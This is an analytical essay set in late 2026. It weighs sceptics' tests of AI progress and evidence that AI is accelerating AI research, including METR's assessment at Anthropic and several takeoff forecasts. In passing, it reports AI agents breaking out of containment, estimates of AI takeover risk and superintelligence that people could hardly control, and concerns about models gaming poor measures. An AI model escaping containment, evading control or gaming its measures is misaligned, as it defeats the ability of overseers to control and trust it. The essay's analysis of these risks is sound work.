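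Wyeth's test is much easier to apply. In mid-2025, a sceptic who used o3 for mathematics said that more than 95% of its proofs of anything nontrivial contained an error. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, where the best score had been about 5% in July 2025. Those problems have known answers, but models were also solving open ones. In a declaration published in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields medallists say that language models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". In October, OpenAI released 372 papers of new results by an internal model. The following month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Kelly and colleagues cite a computer-checked version of the generalised hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable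 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics.

On any fair reading, AI passed Wyeth's test within two years of his setting it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, still wasn't convinced that this meant general progress. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complains that OpenAI disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He says the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might only combine synthetic data with Lean, a program that checks proofs, and have no generality at all. His complaint about disclosure is fair, because a model that proves half the conjectures it attempts is very different from one that proves one in ten thousand, and outsiders can't tell which OpenAI has.

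Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, doubts that theorems are the right measure. He quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "Not theorems, by themselves". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 papers. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, but by far too little to matter. Still, he expects that mathematicians who understood the papers' clever new ideas could do many new things with them.

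If Aaronson is right that the papers contain new ideas, models can produce such ideas, at least when a proof checker can weed out the bad ones. Most sciences have nothing like a proof checker. An AI that far exceeded the best scientists would also have to choose good questions and recognise a promising idea before anyone could test it. Models were still poor at both in late 2026.

### Learning lastingly from experience

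The network inside a language model normally stays the same after training. Unlike a new employee, who can remember a mistake and avoid repeating it, the model can use a lesson only if it is in written notes or in the context window, the text that the model can read at once. LeCun listed persistent memory among the things that language models lacked. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expected them to keep struggling with jobs that depend on many interlocking facts that aren't on the internet, such as the quirks of one company's software.

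Byrnes thinks that the human cortex runs a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. This algorithm lets a person master an unfamiliar business by working at it, while an AI company would have to collect data from people who already run such businesses or build a simulated one for its AI to practise in. His example of what existing AI couldn't do was to write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, and no AI is known to have done that.

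Cotra thought engineers could work around the problem with written notes. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters while growing up. These models reached the level of GPT-2 after some changes to the design and repeated training on the same text. That is impressive for so little text, but GPT-2 could not come close to learning a job.

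GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game by playing it, and its score depended heavily on memory. It scored 62.7% when it could keep only its notes and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. But this learning happened within one session and didn't change the network itself, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI would be better at a job after a year of doing it.

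Byrnes's argument doesn't imply a long wait. He thinks that the missing algorithm may be fairly simple, that a small group could find it, and that human-level AI might then run on a single consumer graphics card, with superintelligence following quickly. Two critics discussed how long the search might take, though neither argument comes close to fixing a date. One replied that short timelines became popular only because language models succeeded. If those models fall short, the critic argued, nothing else suggests that a better algorithm will be found within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's algorithm. The other pointed out that in 2025 it cost only about $200,000 to do roughly as many operations as a human brain does in a lifetime, so many groups could now afford to search.

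### Reliability over long tasks

In 2023 LeCun argued that any system which writes one token at a time must eventually go wrong. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, then the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With e at 0.1%, that is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000.

The formula holds only if the model never corrects a mistake. A model that rereads its reasoning or runs its code can notice an error and fix it, and training like o1's rewards it for doing so. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Neon wrote an average of nearly 10,000 tokens of reasoning per question and still got 96.8% of its answers right. For the formula to give that figure, the error rate would have to be about three per million tokens.

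Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to find out whether models are right every time. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, such as counting different objects in similar pictures. They estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. The last column of the table shows what that figure would be if a model's errors fell at random:

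| Model | One answer correct | All 16 correct | All 16, if errors were random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The models did much better than they would have if their errors had been random, because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

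These results don't show that AI is less reliable than people. People who answered one version from each group were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models, and they weren't tested on repeats or the other variants. If their errors were random, they would get all four variants right on a single pass only about 68% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side, because the researchers removed questions that too many people had missed and kept only ones that some model had failed. Smaller models are clearly erratic, however. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answered 226 questions about satellite data three times each. GPT-6 Luna was right on some passes and wrong on others for 100 questions, compared with 13 for Claude Opus 5.5.

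Real projects are a harder test, and AI does much worse on them. In early 2026 a researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate three pieces of his own work, and the AI failed at all of them (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*). That autumn his colleagues gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models scored 65% on average against the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

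In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the models met the staff standard on any task. On research, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Benchmark results were therefore a poor guide to a model's usefulness at Epoch.

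Other tests of paid work support the same conclusion, but they also show fast improvement. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects that AI completes to a standard a client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers projects that would take people several weeks, with the relevant facts scattered across thousands of emails, messages and files. Fable 5 did best, but met every requirement on only 3% of them. This scoring is strict, since an AI that met each of 20 requirements 85% of the time, independently, would meet all 20 only 4% of the time. But that AI would still miss three requirements on an average project, so a client couldn't hand over the job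 without having to find and fix mistakes.

So AI has passed the test Wyeth thought more demanding, but not the one he thought easier. Models could prove new theorems before they could reliably do a month of a mid-level employee's work. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 also predicted the wrong order.

Ruthenis's prediction about subjects where answers are hard to check also looks more accurate here than it did on the ARC-AGI-3 games. METR's finding that models designed no useful tests of AI fits the prediction. But a model that could do none of the tasks would have scored far below 82%, and the scores are rising, so it would be too strong to say that models have made no gains in these subjects.

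### Physical and visual understanding

LeCun thought that text simply contains too little information about the world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with roughly 20 million bytes a second arriving through the eyes:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

That was about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of early 2024. He concluded that AI would have to learn mainly from video and other senses to reach human level. But much of what people see is repetitive, so a byte of visual data is probably less useful for learning than a byte of text. People blind from birth also develop ordinary human intelligence, which is hard to explain if intelligence depends on visual data.

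In 2022 LeCun thought that no model, however large, could learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly a year later. LeCun's harder examples were practical. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can clear a table and fill a dishwasher without being trained for it. Also in 2022, Marcus offered Musk a bet on five things that AI wouldn't be able to do by 2029, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. An AI could prove a theorem about prime numbers and still be unable to do any of these practical tasks.

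The evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics best on vision. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* to errors of visual perception, mostly miscounted objects and misjudged positions or directions. People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and language, while models did best on mathematics and worst on visual questions.

Longer reasoning, the method behind o1, greatly improved models' mathematics but helped little on visual questions. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, the share of mathematical groups on which it got all 16 answers right rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On visual questions, the share rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

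Newer models are much better at interpreting images, however. On the same strict measure of visual questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable improved from 30.5% to 62.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI's Astra from 73.9% to 90.2% between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. AI has also become fairly good at operating a computer by looking at the screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

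It is unclear whether godlike AI needs any of these abilities. An AI that couldn't count mugs in a photograph might still outthink every strategist and have people do its laboratory work. But it would have trouble with experiments that depend on careful observation, and its progress on those would be limited by how fast people could work.

| Ability | Who named it | Proposed test or example | State in December 2026 |
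| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning through unfamiliar problems | Chollet, Ruthenis | Solve new puzzles and games as efficiently as people do | Passed on ARC-AGI-3; unproven where goals are open-ended |
| Producing new ideas | Wyeth, Benson-Tilsen | Lead a correct and novel paper in mathematics or physics | Passed in mathematics; weak at open-ended research |
| Learning lastingly from experience | Byrnes, LeCun | Found and run a billion-dollar company without help | Learns within a session; lasting learning not shown |
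| Reliability over long tasks | LeCun, Ruthenis, Wyeth | Do a month of an ordinary employee's work | Long software tasks often done; below staff standard at Epoch |
| Physical and visual understanding | LeCun, Marcus | Learn to drive in 20 hours; cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Vision improving fast but uneven; practical tests not met |

### Moved tests or poor proxies

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) accuses sceptics of a "shell game". Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Now that both have happened, he says, some people claim nobody ever doubted it and pick something else that AI can't do yet.

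Aaronson doesn't name these people, and the charge only partly fits the best-known sceptics. Wyeth set his test in advance and called it decisive. Marcus's five tests have been public since 2022, and his complaint that OpenAI had explained too little about the mathematics didn't add a new one. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, has replaced its test twice, but when it launched ARC-AGI-3 it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It now calls Astra's results a major milestone and is considering tests of open-ended innovation.

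Chollet also gave a more lasting standard when o3 came out, saying that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that people still can, but that such tasks don't stay hard for long. It began in May 2026 with questions that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries. By November the best model was getting 98% right.

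The tests themselves were often poor proxies. Sceptics chose tasks that people solve with some general ability, but a machine may manage without it, as chess computers did. Once a test is famous, companies can also train for it, at least indirectly. Suppose that an AI with the general ability would certainly pass, and that one without it would pass with probability q. A sceptic who starts with a 10% belief that the ability is present should, after a pass, believe it with probability

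0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q).

That is 53% if q is 10%, but only 18% if q is 50%. A sceptic who promises to change their mind after a pass is implying that q is small. If they decide only after the pass that q was large, they may be right, but others then have a reason to discount the next test they propose.

The sceptics' best reply is that passing their tests was necessary for godlike AI but not sufficient, so a failure shows that something is missing and a pass shows only that one obstacle has gone. This reply is logically sound, but it makes failed tests much less useful for forecasting. In 2024 they were good evidence that godlike AI didn't exist yet but poor evidence that it was at least five years away, because a score near zero can reach 99.9% in a few months, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

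The world may also get little warning, because the only tests that would settle whether superhuman AI is near are ones that AI will pass when it is already close to AGI. The remaining failures are still informative, because godlike AI would have to excel at strategy, which is largely judgment about messy situations where nobody can check the answer in advance. In November 2026, the best models couldn't yet do a research group's ordinary work to the group's own standard.

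## How AI that speeds up AI research shortens the wait

AI can speed up a research group long before it can do the group's work as well as its members can. It can write the code for an experiment and run it overnight while people decide what to try next. If this produces better AI sooner, and the better AI speeds up research even more, superhuman AI could arrive much earlier than past progress suggests.

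The five-year claim is especially sensitive to how much AI speeds up AI research, because the claim depends on the length of takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Human-level AI at the end of 2027 would leave a year for takeoff before 2029. The claim would probably fail if takeoff took six months, but it would hold if takeoff took five years, even though people who predicted AGI soon would have been right.

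### Why the loop can quicken or fade

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Suppose that every time the total research effort so far doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so software that is twice as efficient gets twice as much research done. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

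2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before.

If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If the first doubling took four months, infinitely many would fit into 14 months, so in practice progress would keep accelerating until it hit a physical limit. If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

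Computing power is the other constraint, because researchers have to test their ideas and thinking faster doesn't create more chips. Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs like these:

progress = [½L^ρ + ½C^ρ]^(1/ρ).

L is research labour, including AI's, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Both start at 1. The number ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. With C held at 1, extra labour speeds up progress by these factors:

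| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The four rows are similar at ten times the labour but differ greatly when labour is unlimited, so even good data on today's modest speed-ups can't show how much AI will eventually speed up AI research.

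### Davidson's model

Davidson's extension of Cotra's model, published in June 2023, includes both effects and also covers the economy around AI. The model is "compute-centric" because it assumes that enough effective compute will produce AI that can do any job. Its estimate of the compute needed was about 10³⁵ operations, roughly five billion times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The model has sixteen main inputs and about fifty lesser ones. Apart from the compute requirement, the most important here are how much less effective compute it takes to produce AI that can do only some jobs, how fast spending, chips and algorithms improve, and how much the tasks AI can't do slow down the rest.

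Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. If the second AI needs, for example, 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. But AI that can do a fifth of all jobs would attract more investment and speed up work on chips and algorithms, so effective compute would grow faster and takeoff would be shorter. Readers discussing Davidson's model at Astral Codex Ten (2023) quote its central estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year after that.

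This estimate can test the five-year claim whatever date one expects for human-level AI. For the claim to be wrong, AI would have had to be able to do 20% of jobs three to four years before the end of 2028, so by about the end of 2024 or 2025. It almost certainly couldn't, since it was still failing at nearly all remote freelance projects in April 2026. The five-year claim therefore looks right on Davidson's central numbers. But effective compute has grown much faster than he assumed, which shortens both takeoff and the wait before it.

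### The case for a slow takeoff

An Astral Codex Ten reader objected that economists generally find a negative ρ for machines and workers, and that nobody had evidence that AI could substitute for people in research. The objection is serious because with a ρ of −1, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the pace.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, leads to a similar worry. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

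1 / [(1 − p) + p/k].

Making 90% of the work a hundred times faster makes the whole only 9.2 times faster, and speeding up that 90% even more can't push the total past ten, because the other 10% takes as long as before. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* treats the fast takeoff in the AI 2027 scenario as a bet that no such remaining share will matter much. But people can rearrange their work around a bottleneck, for instance by running fewer and better-chosen experiments, so the remaining share isn't fixed.

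Other technologies have improved just as steeply and then stopped. Another reader pointed out that aircraft went from about 56 km/h to more than three times the speed of sound in some sixty years but have not become any faster since, even though engineers went from slide rules to supercomputers. The reader conceded that physics explains the limit for aircraft and that nobody knows of a comparable limit on intelligence. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says that competition between companies probably drove progress in 2025 more than technical skill did. If so, adding a great deal of technical skill may speed up progress less than the models assume.

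Until late 2026, people argued about takeoff mostly with reasoning like this, because outsiders had hardly any measurements from inside the companies where AI was supposed to be speeding up research.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment.

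The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

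Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, a reader could see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) Adding the recent unreleased models rules out that reading and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other things had probably contributed in late 2025. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers reported "signs of life". This fits the weak research judgment that Epoch AI and others found in the same models, and it means the speed-up came from people working with AI.

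Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for takeoff, but outsiders can't check it.

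The 1.9 and the 80% therefore deserve different amounts of trust. Other researchers can roughly compare the 1.9 with public benchmark scores, but the 80% is the judgment of a few well-informed people about evidence nobody else is allowed to see. Both concern tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved most. Epoch AI had earlier found that several measures of AI ability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and also warned that progress on tasks that are hard to check might not have sped up. But those first reasoning models can't explain METR's result, because they came out during the period METR used as its baseline.

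### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project took METR's two numbers to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. There are two natural ways to work this out. If AI's 80% is a share of the added speed, the factor is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8. If the causes multiply, it is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

Using the measured 1.9 instead of a round 2 gives 1.72 and 1.67, so 1.7 is a fair summary under either reading of the 80%. The inputs are a much bigger source of error than the choice of reading. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.4 on the multiplying version, even before allowing for doubt about the 80%.

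For overall progress to speed up by a factor of 1.7 or 2, researchers would have to speed up by more than that, because they are only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

She reasons first that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so all the extra speed had to come from better software. If software used to account for half of progress, it must now be improving three times as fast to double overall progress, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it used to account for two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

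Second, she argues that software research needs both labour and experiments. She assumes the two matter equally and that ρ is 0, so progress rises with the square root of labour. To make software improve two to three times as fast with no more computing than planned, labour has to rise by a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so labour has to keep rising to hold the new pace. She estimates that labour would need to rise by a factor of around ten, though she thinks it could easily be much more or less. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

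Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. This agrees surprisingly well, but neither number is firm, which makes the agreement less impressive. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey as weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also pointed to its own research on how badly people judge such uplift.

The calculation also leaves out something a company would be very likely to do. If AI made its researchers far more productive, it would want to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that counting this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

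(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If research compute grows in step with labour, labour accounts for only 55% of the software speed-up. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, so the AI-driven factor would be 2^0.44, or about 1.36.

Tadepalli infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives, and METR didn't verify how Anthropic divides up its compute. Also, if Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, AI arguably still deserves the credit. But a forecast depends more on whether the increase can continue than on what gets the credit. The world's supply of AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a feedback loop that needs ever more chips for experiments will be limited by that growth, unlike a loop driven by labour alone.

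### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed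 that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic already had. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

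The statement shows that Anthropic, which had all the redacted evidence, expected AI to double the pace. It doesn't settle whether AI had already done so, because expecting the speed-up is enough under the policy. Anthropic was about to sell shares, which might have tempted it to exaggerate its progress, but the statement also drew attention to the danger of its product.

### Why the AI Futures Project moved its dates

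METR's result surprised Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months earlier they had published forecasts from their model, and even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. They estimated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Greenblatt's guess for the year, 1.15 to 1.3 times, was also low.

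Their new forecasts focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers. In August Kokotajlo gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. In November everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development down. They used six methods:

| Method | What it extends | Date for the SAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
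| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | How much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much extra speed each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
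| Davidson's simple model | The loop itself, assuming that it quickens without extra chips | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures model | Only those runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method assumes only that the faster pace of the past year continues, not that the loop speeds up further. The next two also leave out any further speed-up from automation, which should make their estimates cautious, although the staff may have overestimated their own uplift. Todd independently extended the same automation data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

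To produce the filtered model, the group ran its August model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of those runs reach a SAR by February 2027. But runs that passed the filter were rare, even in Kokotajlo's version. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, growth was slower and the dates came later. The August model had also just made a large error, which may have a cause that none of its runs include. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

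The six methods also provide less support than six independent forecasts would, because METR's estimate directly determines the filtered model and three of the other methods use Anthropic's data about itself. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, several of the dates would all have to move later.

When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance and the measurement has wide error bars, some of the surprise probably comes from measurement error. But the result had a precedent that forecasters could have used. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. I expect a careful forecaster would move substantially toward the filtered model's date after this one measurement, but not all the way.

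The group's forecast for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matters more to the five-year claim than its SAR forecast. The group gave a 35 to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. A TED-AI would not necessarily be godlike, but if there were then a 50% chance of godlike AI within a year, this route alone would give an 18 to 33% chance of godlike AI before 2029.

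### How others reacted

Paul Christiano made the boldest forecast of the prominent outsiders. He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead safety work at the US government's AI safety institute, and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives roughly a one in three chance that superintelligence will exist within a year if development doesn't slow. By superintelligence he means AI "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have very little chance of controlling. If the yearly chance stayed the same after the first year, the total chance would reach about 58% by the end of 2028.

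Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if companies continued at full speed. He thinks they should stop improving their algorithms "right now", until they can keep their models and methods from being stolen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If companies did stop, the wait would be longer than he forecast, which makes his forecast hard to score.

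The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that models were held back by their inability to learn on the job. He still thinks so, and notes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. Yet he now expects superintelligence by 2030. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining poor at most jobs. It could then make as much progress in a year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would give models the abilities they lack.

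Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that the hard part is defining what to measure. She argued that training AI on a poor measure produces AI that scores well but lacks the ability, and that much of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that can't be gamed. Patel answered with a study he had paid for, which compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and it came mostly from filtering text and generating more of it, which machine-learning researchers can do without outside experts. The study addresses the worry about data better than the worry about measures. How well models predict text is a good guide to general progress, but people didn't learn from it that models would be so poor at choosing research questions.

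Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was less moved by METR's report because he had already expected something like it. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He is cautious because past data are noisy and, when progress feeds on itself, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration leads to a large error in the predicted date.

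Some people inside the companies had expected this for months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) in May that AI had at least a 60% chance of being able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. But Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled, and one of Patel's readers, who used AI at work every day, saw nothing like the acceleration he described. Both observations are consistent with METR's figures, which cover well-specified tasks and include models that no customer could use yet, but they suggest that the speed-up hadn't spread far beyond such tasks.

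Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the most developed case against a fast takeoff. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo trace most of their disagreement to whether AI can keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data, that is, whether r stays above 1 and ρ stays close to 0. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, thinks the evidence is too thin for much confidence and gives such self-improvement a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%, because he expects AI to take over AI research completely, probably in 2027, and weaknesses such as slow learning to disappear soon afterwards.

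METR's data doesn't show which of the two men is right, because at a modest speed-up, a loop that will soon fade looks almost the same as one that will run away. The pace through 2027 would be better evidence, since a fading loop should start to show by then despite better models. Both men agree that even Erdil's 20% is high enough for governments to need a plan, a view that would have sounded odd from a sceptic in 2024.
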